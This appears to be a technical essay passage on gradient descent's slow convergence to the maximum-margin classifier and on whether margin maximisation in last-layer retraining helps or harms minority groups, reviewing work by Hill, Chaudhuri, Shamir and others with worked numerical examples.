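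w(t+1) = w(t) − θ_t ∇L(w(t)) / L(w(t)).

Normalised gradient descent divides the step size by the current loss L, so that step t multiplies the gradient by θ_t/L. With the exponential loss and examples no longer than 1, the length of the gradient is always between γL and L, where γ is the maximum margin. Each step therefore has a length between γθ_t and θ_t, however small the loss is. Nacson and colleagues let θ_t shrink like 1/√t and proved that the gap between the classifier's margin and γ then falls like (log t)/√t.

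Ji and Telgarsky showed that θ_t need not shrink at all. For the exponential loss, their bound on the directional error is a multiple of

log n / (θ_0 + θ_1 + … + θ_(t−1)).

Ordinary gradient descent fits the same formula. A fixed step size η gives θ_t = ηL(w(t)), which shrinks roughly like 1/t, so the sum of the θ_t grows like log t and the error falls like 1/log t. Raising the step size to 1/L(w(t)), which grows exponentially during training, gives θ_t = 1. The sum is then t, and the error falls like 1/t.

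The proof tracks the influence of each example instead of the weights. At step t, example n has a share q_n proportional to e^(−w·x_n), with the shares summing to 1. (As before, the features of negative examples have been multiplied by −1.) The normalised gradient is then −Σ q_n x_n, which is minus a weighted average of the examples. As w moves, the shares change so that this average gets shorter. The shortest possible average is the point nearest the origin in the region the examples enclose. It has length γ and points in the maximum-margin direction. Gradient descent on the weights is therefore also a standard algorithm, called mirror descent, for finding that point.

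Faster algorithms exist for that second problem. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky, 2021) applies Nesterov acceleration, a classic way of speeding up smooth optimisation, to the shares and translates the result back into an update for the weights. This update is normalised gradient descent with an unusual form of momentum. Ordinary momentum, without the normalisation, still converged only logarithmically when Soudry and colleagues tried it on their 16-point example.

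| Method | Margin gap after t steps |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed step size | 1/log t |
| Normalised gradient descent, θ_t = 1/√(t+1) | (log t)/√t |
| Normalised gradient descent, θ_t = 1 | 1/t |
| Momentum method of Ji and colleagues | (log t)/t² |

For 240 examples of length at most 1 and a maximum margin of 0.1, the bound for the momentum method guarantees a margin of at least 0.096 after 1,000 steps. The bound for normalised gradient descent with a constant step size guarantees only 0.035 at that point, and doesn't guarantee 0.096 until about 17,000 steps.

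These guarantees are for the exponential loss. Ji and Telgarsky also proved a 1/t rate for the margin with the logistic loss, but only after a warm-up phase of (256 log n)²/γ² steps, which is almost 200 million for the same 240 examples. The method probably needs far fewer steps than that.

Normalisation also lowered test error when Nacson and colleagues trained whole networks using the full dataset at every step. The error fell from 1.91% to 1.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 9.90% to 6.93% on CIFAR-10. These improvements are hard to attribute to the margin, since larger steps also change which features the network learns. Conventional training of the same CIFAR-10 network, with small batches, momentum and weight decay, gave an even lower error of 4.45%.

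### A low loss is not a large margin

Scaling up the weights lowers the loss without moving the boundary, so the loss can fall quickly while the direction of the weights stays the same. In the toy example, multiplying the weights by 10 after 1,000 steps lowers the training loss from 0.001 to less than 10^(−21). Proving that some choice of large or adaptive step sizes lowers the loss quickly therefore doesn't prove that it finds the maximum margin quickly.

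Normalised gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction in far fewer steps, but it still has to reach extremely small losses to get close. After t steps of ordinary gradient descent, the loss is about 1/t and the directional error about 1/log t. With normalised gradient descent and a constant step size, the loss falls exponentially in t and the error falls like 1/t. In both cases the error is roughly proportional to 1/log(1/loss), so at a given loss the direction is about as far off with normalisation as without it.

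Multiplying the weights can be useful if training continues afterwards. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) uses this idea in a method that shrinks the margin gap exponentially with the number of steps. The toy example suggests why rescaling can work. The background weight settles at 1.47, whatever the size of the bird weight. Doubling both weights raises the background weight to 2.94, and later updates push it back toward 1.47 while the bird weight does not shrink back, which halves the directional error. If the steps are normalised, each round of doubling and correcting takes about the same number of steps, so the error halves at regular intervals.

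### Good accuracy can come much earlier

Slow convergence of the direction would matter less if the classifier were already accurate along the way. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proved that under some conditions it is. Suppose that a linear classifier separates the whole population, not just the training sample, with margin γ, and that no example is longer than 1. Train on m random examples with the logistic loss and a step size of 1. With high probability, the test error after T steps is then at most about

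1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for every T. After about m steps the second term dominates, and no learning algorithm can do much better than that term in this setting. Further training neither helps nor hurts the bound.

The proof needs most examples to have a reasonable margin, but it doesn't need the weights to be near ŵ. The margin follows from two facts. First, when the loss has fallen to ε, the weight vector can't be very long, because a fairly short multiple of ŵ has the same loss, and gradient descent never goes farther from the origin than twice the length of that multiple. Second, if the average loss is ε, only a few examples can have a loss much greater than ε. Most examples therefore have a large w·x_n even after dividing by the length of w.

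For γ = 0.01, in the idealised case of infinitely small steps and the exponential loss, at least 90% of the training examples have a margin of γ/4 or more at time 1,000,000, and at least 99% do at time 100,000,000. A guarantee based on the directional error would need roughly e^100 (about 10^43) steps.

But this result bounds average error, and a small group contributes little to the average. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, its error rate can be as high as the overall error divided by p. Dividing the bound's second term by p gives 1/(γ²mp), where mp is roughly the number of training examples from that group. For the 56 waterbirds on land and a margin of 0.1, this is 1.8, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that the test images are separable, which real ones rarely are.

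Shamir constructed a dataset that shows how badly a small group can do before gradient descent converges, although he built it to show that the bounds on the training margins can't be improved much. A majority group sits at (1, 0) and a minority group at (−1/2, 3γ). Early in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the majority and increases the first weight, which pushes the minority further onto the wrong side. The minority has enough influence to turn the boundary only after the majority's loss has become small. With a step size of at most 1, every minority example stays misclassified for at least 0.04/(γ²p) steps.

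If the minority is 1.2% of the data, as waterbirds on land are in the Waterbirds dataset, and γ is 0.01, this is more than 30,000 steps. Once the model classifies the majority correctly, the average training error is only 1.2%, even though the model still misclassifies every minority example.

### Solving for the maximum margin directly

With frozen features, standard software can find the maximum-margin classifier directly by solving the hard-margin SVM, a convex problem with a single solution. This avoids the slow convergence of gradient descent on the logistic loss.

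The batch perceptron is a very simple method that directly increases the smallest margin by gradient ascent, without a logistic or exponential loss. Ji and colleagues ran it on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, which are linearly separable, and it beat the earlier methods based on normalised gradients. On the digits 3 and 5, which are not separable, it did worse than the methods based on the exponential loss. A hard-margin SVM has no solution on such data, so the usual choice is a soft-margin SVM, which allows some errors but penalises them.

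## How close does a retrained last layer get on real held-out sets?

Gradient descent can approach a maximum-margin classifier only if the held-out set is separable, because otherwise none exists. Hill and colleagues used four held-out sets of very different sizes. The Waterbirds set is almost certainly separable, but the CivilComments and MultiNLI sets probably aren't, which limits what we can learn from the measurements on them.

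### Which held-out sets are separable?

ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features per image to its last layer. BERT-Base, the language model that Hill and colleagues used for the two text datasets, passes 768 per text.

| Dataset | Held-out examples | Features | Features per example | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 959 | 2,048 | 2.1 | almost certainly |
| CelebA | about 9,900 | 2,048 | 0.21 | unclear |
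| CivilComments | about 22,600 | 768 | 0.034 | probably not |
| MultiNLI | about 41,200 | 768 | 0.019 | probably not |

Waterbirds has fewer held-out examples than features. Unless some of the 959 feature vectors are weighted sums of the others, the equations w·x_n = y_n have an exact solution for any choice of labels, so the separability of this set is no evidence that its features are good. The maximum-margin classifier also has to agree with every label in the set, including wrong ones, and Waterbirds contains some that Hill and colleagues left uncorrected.

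When there are more examples than features, separability depends on how well the features predict the labels. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out the exact relationship for Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model. They let the dataset grow while keeping the number of features per example fixed. If that ratio is above a certain threshold, the probability that the data are separable tends to 1, and if it is below the threshold, the probability tends to 0. For two equally common classes, the threshold is

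min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²].

V is the standardised score of the best possible linear classifier, multiplied by the label, so it is negative when that classifier is wrong. Z is an independent standard normal variable. If the features carry no information about the labels, the best choice is t = 0 and the threshold is 1/2. If the best classifier is almost always right, V is rarely negative, so a large negative t makes tV − Z negative nearly all the time and the threshold falls toward zero.

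Unequal classes also lower the threshold, to 0.255 features per example for a 90/10 split with uninformative features. In simulations of this case with 4,000 examples, Candès and Sur found that the data were separable in every trial above a ratio of 0.28 and in none below 0.24. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from Gaussian features to a wider family of elliptical distributions.

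For small error rates, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.8 times the error rate of the best linear classifier. CivilComments has 0.034 features per example, so it would be separable only if some linear classifier had an error rate below about 2% on new comments. MultiNLI has three labels, and a classifier that separates all three also separates any two of them. Any two labels cover about 27,500 held-out examples, or 0.028 features per example, so the error rate on each pair of labels would have to be below about 1.6%. BERT-Base typically does much worse on both tasks, misclassifying several percent of the comments and well over a tenth of the sentence pairs.

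It is hard to tell whether CelebA's held-out set is separable. The ERM network of Kirichenko and colleagues had an average error of 4.7%, which suggests a separability threshold of roughly 0.09. CelebA's ratio of 0.21 is well above this, so the held-out set would be separable if its features were Gaussian.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, describe the data for last-layer retraining as "frequently inseparable". They trained a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA and found that just three directions accounted for 99% of the variance in its features.

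Low variance alone doesn't prevent separation, because if a feature shrinks by a factor of 100, a weight 100 times larger gives the same result. But a classifier that relies on features that hardly vary has a tiny margin. If CelebA is separable only because of the last 1% of the variance, gradient descent would need very large weights to classify every example correctly, so during any normal amount of training the set would behave as if it were not separable. A linear program, which Candès and Sur used in their simulations, can determine whether a particular dataset is separable.

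### How far the layer was from the SVM

Hill and colleagues measured how close a retrained last layer gets to the maximum-margin classifier on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They reinitialised the last layer of a ResNet-50 or BERT-Base and trained it on the held-out set at a constant learning rate of 0.001. They also fitted an SVM to the same features and tracked the directional error between the two sets of weights, averaged over three random seeds.

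After ten times the standard number of training steps, the layer still had not converged to the SVM. This slow convergence is not limited to one architecture. Hill and colleagues got the same result on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a transformer-based image network about the size of ResNet-50. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they reported it for two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and BERT-Tiny.

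The theory also predicts slow convergence. Retraining normally ran for as many epochs as ERM, which was 100 on Waterbirds. With ERM's batch size of 32, this comes to about 3,000 steps. If the directional error after t steps is proportional to 1/log t, going from 3,000 steps to 30,000 reduces it by only about 22%.

The long run used a learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of what Hill and colleagues used in their other retraining experiments, so it was roughly equivalent to only one standard run at the usual rate. This makes it a good guide to the layers whose accuracy they reported elsewhere in the paper, which presumably hadn't converged either. But we can infer little from it about what ten times as much training at the usual rate would achieve.

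On CivilComments, the directional error may remain because the data are not separable, rather than because convergence is slow. In that case there is no hard-margin SVM to approach, and Hill and colleagues don't say what they fitted instead. If they fitted a soft-margin SVM, gradient descent would generally end at a different classifier, and the error would level off above zero however long training continued.

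Waterbirds avoids this problem, but two smaller ones remain. With 959 examples and 2,048 features, training cannot change the layer's starting weights in at least 1,089 directions, and the weights left there add to the directional error. Also, Hill and colleagues' SVM does not penalise the intercept, while the one gradient descent converges to does, so some error, possibly small, could remain even in the limit.

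Two classifiers can also make nearly the same predictions despite a large directional error. Suppose there are two independent, normally distributed features with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The classifiers (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a directional error of 0.77, on a scale where 1.41 is a right angle, but they disagree on only about 0.3% of examples because the second feature is almost always too small to change the sign of the score. If most of the variance in real features lies in a few directions, as Stromberg and colleagues found, a retrained layer could be far from the SVM in direction and still label nearly every image the same way. Counting how often the two disagree on test images in each group would be more informative than measuring directional error.

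### Whether the training features had collapsed

The first part of the hypothesis is that the training features collapse to their class means during ERM. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) explains that the last layer of a fully collapsed network picks the class with the nearest mean.

Hill and colleagues tested for collapse with a measure called NC1, which compares the spread of the features within classes with the spread between the class means:

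NC1 = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † denotes the pseudo-inverse. For two classes, NC1 reduces to 2s²/d², where d is the distance between the means and s² is the within-class variance along the line joining them. NC1 is 0.125 when the means are four standard deviations apart, and zero under complete collapse.

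On all four datasets, NC1 fell during the first few epochs of ERM and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The final values for the training and held-out features were within a factor of ten of each other. Swin-Tiny gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The workshop version had found more collapse in the smaller networks. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, NC1 was at least ten times larger for the held-out features than for the training features by the end of training, although the collapse was incomplete at the standard number of epochs. CelebA and CivilComments showed no such gap, so the evidence against collapse is fairly consistent for those two datasets and more mixed for Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

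The larger experiment may also have measured the wrong features. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features for ResNet-50, which is 2,048 features at each of 49 positions in the image, but the last layer sees only the average over those positions. Two photographs of the same species can have similar averages even if they differ a lot position by position because the bird is in a different place. For BERT-Base on CivilComments, they list 168,960 features, or 768 for each of 220 positions in the text, while the last layer normally receives a single vector of 768. If they calculated NC1 from these longer vectors, as seems likely from the feature counts, the features that the last layer actually uses may have collapsed further than reported.

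Vectors of that length make the covariance matrices too large to store, so Hill and colleagues estimated NC1 using random vectors, ten for the image datasets and three for the text datasets. They argue that this few vectors are enough because the relative error shrinks as the number of features grows. This assumes that the matrix Σ_W Σ_B† has many singular values of similar size. With two classes, however, the matrix has rank one, so their variance formula gives a standard error of at least 45% of the true value with ten vectors and 82% with three, before averaging over seeds.

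This noise is probably not enough to overturn the main result. It is proportional to NC1, so a fall to nearly zero would still have been obvious. Smaller differences between the training and held-out features are much harder to judge, and they could matter because the hypothesis can hold even when collapse is partial. In the toy version of Waterbirds, anything that pulls the minority images toward the majority-dominated class mean makes the background look more useful than it is.

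### Whether a larger margin went with better accuracy

Moving toward the maximum margin might still help a layer that never reaches it. Hill and colleagues looked for signs of this by correlating each group's smallest margin on the held-out set with its test accuracy. If a large margin protects small groups, the two should rise together. The table gives the range of correlations across groups. The last two columns come from the workshop version, where they also used each group's average margin.

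| Dataset | Smallest margin, ResNet-50 or BERT-Base | Smallest margin, Swin-Tiny | Smallest margin, ResNet-18 or BERT-Tiny | Average margin, ResNet-18 or BERT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.38 | −0.42 to 0.66 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 | not tested | 0.11 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
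| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | not tested | 0.03 to 0.73 | 0.82 to 0.93 |

Hill and colleagues concluded that the smallest margin is not well correlated with accuracy. This fits the results on CivilComments, where the correlations for BERT-Base are close to zero. The correlations near 0.5 on CelebA fit it less well.

But the correlations may not mean much in either direction. Hill and colleagues calculated them across three seeds and don't say how many measurements went into each. If it was only three, one per seed, a correlation of at least 0.5 in size would appear two times in three even if margin and accuracy were unrelated. The four Waterbirds values are so similar that they may come from more measurements, such as several points during each training run. But measurements from the same run would not be independent, so the effective sample would still be small.

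The definition of the margin causes more trouble. Hill and colleagues define it as the smallest value of y·f(x) over only the correctly classified examples, where f(x) is the classifier's score. If four examples are at signed distances 0.1, 2, 3 and 4 from the boundary, all four are classified correctly and the smallest margin is 0.1. If the boundary then moves by 0.2, the distances become −0.1, 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8. Accuracy falls to 75%, but the smallest margin rises to 1.8 because the misclassified example no longer counts.

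When no linear classifier can separate a set, the smallest margin is just the distance from the boundary to the closest correctly classified example. In a group of thousands of examples, that distance is nearly always close to zero. The near-zero correlations on CivilComments are therefore what one would expect, whether or not margins matter on separable data.

The margin as defined is also not divided by the norm of the weights, which keeps growing during training on separable data. A longer run can therefore have a larger margin even if its boundary is no better placed.

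The average margin includes misclassified examples as negative values, so it is bound to be related to accuracy on the held-out set, and it is not surprising that it sometimes predicts test accuracy better. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments by one of the co-authors, treats this as further evidence against the margin explanation. However, the advantage is large and consistent only on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the average margin correlates positively with accuracy for the two minority groups and negatively for the two majority groups.

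Zhang also concludes that convergence to the SVM is too slow to explain the gains from retraining. The experiments show that the gains can't depend on the layer reaching the SVM, but they don't rule out a benefit from getting partway there. In the toy version of Waterbirds, for example, the classifier had most of the possible margin after 1,000 steps.

Slow convergence also doesn't show whether the SVM would be any better for small groups. Measuring the SVM's worst-group accuracy would test this directly. Hill and colleagues had already fitted the SVMs, so the measurement would have taken almost no extra work, but they don't report it. If the SVM did better than the retrained layer, faster methods for maximising the margin would be worth using. If it did worse, slow convergence would be helping the small groups.

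Waterbirds would be the cleanest dataset for this test because its held-out set is almost certainly separable. The test would need many random splits, because a fifth of the training data contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, and the maximum-margin boundary could shift noticeably depending on which 11 they are.

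## When is the maximum-margin classifier also the best one for the worst group?

Hill and colleagues did not report their SVMs' worst-group accuracy, so the case for the maximum margin rests mostly on theory. They cited theory by Chaudhuri and colleagues, who wanted to explain why subsampling, the method DFR uses to balance its groups, often improves worst-group accuracy even though it can throw away most of the data. Chaudhuri and colleagues assumed that training reaches the hard-margin SVM and worked out how imbalance moves its boundary. They found that the SVM can be the best classifier for the worst group or a poor one, depending on the group sizes and on how far the outliers in each group spread.

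### Extreme points decide where the boundary falls

In the earlier picture of pins and rubber bands, the area inside each band is the convex hull of that class. If A is the set of negative examples and B the set of positive ones, the SVM's weights are the unit vector w that maximises

min over x in B of w·x − max over x in A of w·x.

This is the gap between the two hulls, measured along w, and the boundary runs through its middle. To find the boundary, we need to know how extreme the most extreme of n examples is likely to be. Extreme value theory is the branch of probability that studies this.

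The tail function U(n) is the value that a single random draw exceeds with probability 1/n. The largest of n draws is usually close to U(n). The table compares a normal distribution with a uniform one, both with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Number of draws n | U(n), normal | U(n), uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 1.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 1.73 |

The normal column keeps growing, roughly like √(2 log n). The uniform column stops at 1.73, the edge of the distribution.

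The main theorem of extreme value theory, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, sorts distributions by how the maximum of a large sample behaves. The Gumbel type includes the normal and exponential distributions. The Weibull type includes distributions with a finite upper limit, such as the uniform. The Fréchet type has heavy tails, so very large values are fairly common. Chaudhuri and colleagues blame "heavy tails" in their abstract, but their theorems cover only the Gumbel and Weibull types, and the normal distribution is usually called light-tailed. The distinction that matters here is whether the largest value keeps increasing as the sample grows or levels off at a limit.

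### A one-dimensional example

The numbers in this example are not from the paper. Suppose there is one feature, normally distributed with variance 1 in each class. The majority class has 10,000 examples centred at −4, and the minority class has 100 centred at +4. By symmetry, the boundary with the lowest worst-class error is at 0, where each class has an error rate of about 0.003%.

The highest majority example is typically at −4 + 3.72 = −0.28, and the lowest minority example at 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. The SVM puts its boundary halfway between them, at about 0.70. The minority mean is then 3.30 standard deviations from the boundary instead of 4, which raises the minority error rate to about 0.05%, or 15 times the best value.

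If we discard all but 100 of the majority examples, the highest remaining one is typically at −1.67 and the boundary moves back to near 0. The boundary still varies by about 0.3 between subsamples, which leaves a worst-class error near 0.01%. Subsampling helps only because the SVM uses the data so poorly. A boundary halfway between the two class averages would use all 10,100 examples and typically land within about 0.05 of the right place.

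With uniform noise of the same variance, the SVM's boundary moves by only about 0.02, because 100 draws already come close to the edge of the distribution.

The normal case undermines one of the original attractions of the maximum margin, that a group would not count for more merely because it was large. A larger group produces more extreme outliers, so its size still affects the SVM. In this example, the SVM's boundary is at 0.70, which is much closer to the boundary that minimises *average* error, at log(100)/8 or 0.58, than to 0. Group size therefore shifts both boundaries by about the same amount.

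Chaudhuri and colleagues proved the general version of this result. For Gumbel-type distributions, the SVM's boundary shifts by about half the tail gap, U(p) − U(m), where p and m are the sizes of the majority and minority classes. The worst-class error is then between 1/p and 1/m, while subsampling reduces it to about 1/p.

Their more explicit theorem for Gaussians (normal distributions) shows that the ratio of the two errors grows as the minority becomes rarer. But its constants are so loose that the bounds guarantee an advantage for subsampling only when the majority is more than 10^14 times the size of the minority. The worked example is a better guide to the size of the effect.

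The paper's summary states that subsampling makes no difference for bounded distributions, but its theorem is weaker. For uniform noise, the theorem shows that the full dataset does at least as well as the subsample with probability at least about 1/16. This rules out a guarantee that subsampling nearly always helps, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

### From classes to groups

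In Waterbirds, each class has its own minority group. Imbalance then changes the direction of the boundary instead of moving it to one side.

Chaudhuri and colleagues modelled this with four groups whose examples have the same distribution around different centres. In Waterbirds terms, the bird feature is centred at +M or −M depending on the label, and the background feature at +S or −S depending on the background. The two majority groups have p examples each, and the two minority groups have m each. The invariant classifier, which uses only the bird, has the lowest possible worst-group error in this model. The spurious classifier weights the bird and the background in the ratio M to S, which would be ideal without the minority groups.

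They proved two results about which one the SVM approaches:

- **The tails keep spreading.** If the tail gap U(p) − U(m) is larger than 2S by a small allowance for random variation, the SVM converges to the spurious classifier as p grows. Subsampling the groups gives a lower worst-group error with high probability.
- **The tail gap vanishes.** If the tail gap shrinks to zero relative to 2S as both group sizes grow, the SVM converges to the invariant classifier.

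A short calculation shows where the condition on 2S comes from. Let w₁ be the weight on the bird and w₂ the weight on the background, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. Ignoring random variation, the nearest example in each kind of group is at these distances from the boundary:

- majority: w₁M + w₂S − U(p)
- minority: w₁M − w₂S − U(m)

The SVM maximises the smaller of the two distances. If the tail gap is more than 2S, the majority distance is smaller for every choice of weights, so the SVM maximises w₁M + w₂S. This gives the spurious classifier, and deleting every minority example would not change it.

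When the gap is smaller, adding too much weight to the background brings the minority examples too close to the boundary. The best w₂ is therefore the smaller of (U(p) − U(m))/(2S) and S/√(M² + S²), which is its value in the spurious classifier. The next table applies this formula to normal features with M = 4, 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group. The lowest possible worst-group error is again 0.003%.

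| Background centre S | Background weight ÷ bird weight | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.014% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.11% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.06% |

Only the first row meets the condition for the harmful case, because the tail gap is 1.39, and the harm there is mild. When the background feature is weak, the spurious classifier still relies mostly on the bird, so it is less harmful than its name suggests. The largest errors are in the middle rows, where neither theorem determines the outcome for a dataset of a given size. With S = 2, the minority groups' error is about 36 times the lowest possible error.

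Normal features do not always lead to the harmful case either. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Gaussian example, m is a fractional power of p, such as √p, so the group ratio falls toward zero as the dataset grows. If the ratio stays fixed instead, the tail gap shrinks to zero and the SVM converges to the invariant classifier, but extremely slowly. At a group ratio of 1%, the gap is 1.39 when p is 10,000, 1.03 when p is a million, and 0.67 when p is a trillion.

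Even then, a converging direction doesn't guarantee the lowest error. In the formula above, the background subtracts up to half the tail gap from the minority's distance to the boundary. As p grows, M also has to grow to keep the data separable, and small shifts change error rates a lot far out in a normal tail. A rough calculation for a fixed group ratio suggests that the minority error stays at about √(p/m) times the best achievable error, or ten times at a ratio of 1%, even as the direction converges and both errors go to zero.

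### What this means for the free lunch

The maximum-margin classifier is therefore also the best one for the worst group, as Hill and colleagues hoped, when the features have bounded tails or the groups are balanced. With Gaussian-like features and a fixed imbalance, the two classifiers match only in direction, and only at enormous sample sizes. The free-lunch result came from a held-out set as imbalanced as the training data. If that set's features have spreading tails, the theory predicts that getting closer to the maximum margin would harm the minority groups.

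We can estimate the tail gap for the Waterbirds held-out set that Hill and colleagues used. A random fifth of the training data has about 700 landbirds on land and 37 on water, and about 211 waterbirds on water and 11 on land. If each group were normally distributed, the tail gap would be about 1.1 standard deviations for landbirds and 1.3 for waterbirds, close to the 1.39 in the worked example. In the original form of DFR, which balances the groups, the gap would be zero.

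### The test on real features

Chaudhuri and colleagues looked for the effect in Waterbirds and CelebA. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each dataset, then trained a new last layer on either imbalanced data or a group-balanced subsample. They repeated this using only the four principal components that explained about 99% of the variance in the features, because their theory applies best in low dimensions. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

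| Dataset and features | Imbalanced data | Subsampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all 2,048 features | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds, four components | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA, all 2,048 features | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA, four components | 40% | 83% |

Subsampling helped greatly in every case, and about as much with four components as with all the features. With all the features, average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds and fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA.

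The theory predicts these results, but they would look much the same if the theory were irrelevant. Four features are very unlikely to separate a dataset as large as CelebA, and on inseparable data larger groups have more influence on the classifier, whatever their tails look like. Balancing the groups would help for that reason alone. Chaudhuri and colleagues also trained the last layer with Adam for 100 epochs instead of solving for the SVM, and Adam generally tends to maximize a different margin.

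For more direct evidence about tails, they plotted histograms of each group along the top four components. They called the groups long-tailed because the histograms did not look uniform. This is a weak test, since many bounded distributions don't look uniform either. In fact, every feature of a fixed image network is bounded, because pixel values are bounded.

The answer depends on whether the extremes are still spreading at the sample sizes in question. One could check this by comparing the most extreme of the p majority examples with the most extreme of m examples drawn from the same group, but the paper does not report this comparison. It would be better to fit an exact SVM to separable held-out features, with and without subsampling, and check whether the groups with the largest tail gaps gain the most.

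### Do the assumptions fit held-out features?

The theorems about spreading tails assume that the class centres move apart as the dataset grows. With only a few features, this is the only way to keep a growing, normally distributed sample separable, and it makes classification so easy that the best classifier is wrong less than about once in p examples. The errors in the worked examples are therefore hundredths of a percent, whereas DFR gets about 7% of the worst Waterbirds group wrong. If real held-out sets with errors that large are separable, it is because they have so many features.

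Chaudhuri and colleagues extend their results to more dimensions, but only when the most extreme value is nearly the same in every direction. For n samples from a Gaussian, their bound on how much this value varies is proportional to d/√(2 log n), where d is the number of dimensions. With 2,048 features, n would have to be far greater than e^(2,000,000) for the bound to be small. For Gaussians, their high-dimensional theorem for imbalanced classes requires the majority class to have more than roughly m^16 samples, where m is the size of the minority class. A minority class of 100 would therefore need a majority of more than 10^32.

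Other researchers have studied the opposite situation, in which the data are separable because there are many features. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, kept the number of examples fixed and let the number of features go to infinity, with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. Almost every example then becomes a support vector, so the outliers no longer have a special role. For two classes with the same signal strength s and no intercept, the SVM's minority error approaches

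Q(s·m/√(m + p)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

With s = 0.3, p = 10,000 and m = 100, the minority error is 38%. Discarding majority examples until both classes have 100 lowers it to 1.7%. If the SVM also learns an intercept, the worst-class error on the imbalanced data approaches 100%. The harm in this model comes from noise in the majority examples, so subsampling can help the maximum-margin classifier a great deal even when extreme values play no part.

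Here too, another repair works better than discarding data. Requiring a larger margin for the minority class, in the right proportion, uses all the examples and lowers the error in the same case to 0.14%. Mor and Carmon found that their formulas closely matched simulations with 100,000 features. They also trained a kernel SVM, a nonlinear version of the same method, on real image features with 500 examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, and it too did badly on the worst class.

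Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied the intermediate case, where the numbers of examples and features are comparable, so the distance between the classes can stay fixed as the dataset grows. They too found that the SVM's error on the minority class rises toward 100% as that class's share of the data shrinks.

They also worked out when the maximum-margin classifier is good enough without adjustment, assuming the imbalance grows with the number of features d. The number of minority examples is m, and the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them is r standard deviations of the noise.

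| Condition | Ordinary SVM | SVM with a shifted boundary |
|---|---|---|
| m·r² much larger than d | both errors go to zero | both errors go to zero |
| m·r² much smaller than d, m·r⁴ much larger than d | minority error goes to 100% | both errors go to zero |
| m·r⁴ much smaller than d | no better than guessing | no better than guessing |

The repair in the middle row keeps the SVM's direction and only moves its boundary toward the majority class. This works because class imbalance mostly harms the intercept. It would not work for groups in the model of Chaudhuri and colleagues, where each class has its own minority group, so moving the boundary to help waterbirds on land would hurt landbirds on water by the same amount.

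Another assumption is that all groups have the same spread. If the minority class in the one-dimensional example had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, the SVM on the full data would put its boundary at 1.16, still nearly five minority standard deviations from that class's centre. Subsampling would move the boundary to 0.47 and more than triple the worst-class error, because the wider majority class would then have the higher error. Equal numbers are best for the worst group only if the groups are about equally hard to classify.

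### Why classical margin bounds don't protect a small group

There is an older argument for large margins, and it makes no assumptions about tails. Hill and colleagues trace it to Bartlett and colleagues (1998) and to Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002). Results of this kind bound the error on new data by roughly

(share of training examples with margin below γ) + R/(γ√n),

ignoring constants and a small term for bad luck in the sample. Here R is the length of the longest example and n is the number of examples. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, the first part is zero, and a larger margin gives a smaller bound.

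Like Shamir's bound, this one limits average error, so it guarantees little for a small group. It can be applied to a single group, because it holds for all linear classifiers at once, however they were trained, but n is then the size of that group. With R = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the second part of the bound is 1.3 for the 56 waterbirds on land in the full training set and 3.0 for the 11 in the held-out set. Both values exceed 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound again guarantees nothing.

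Bounds like these also can't explain why subsampling works. Chaudhuri and colleagues make this point about related bounds, which cover the worst classifier that fits the training data perfectly. Discarding examples lets more classifiers fit, so the worst of them cannot be better than before.

The margin bound has a similar problem in the one-dimensional example. Subsampling increases the margin from 0.98 to 1.67 but cuts the number of examples from 10,100 to 200, so the bound becomes about four times larger. The bound is a fair guide to average error, which rises about fivefold when the boundary moves from 0.70 to 0, but not to the minority class's error, which falls.

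Lyu and colleagues add that margin bounds ignore the distribution of the data and may therefore be far too cautious. A group could do well without such a guarantee. But reducing the second part of the bound to 10% at a margin of 0.1 would require about 10,000 examples from that group, too many for it to count as small.

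## When does maximising the margin hurt small groups?

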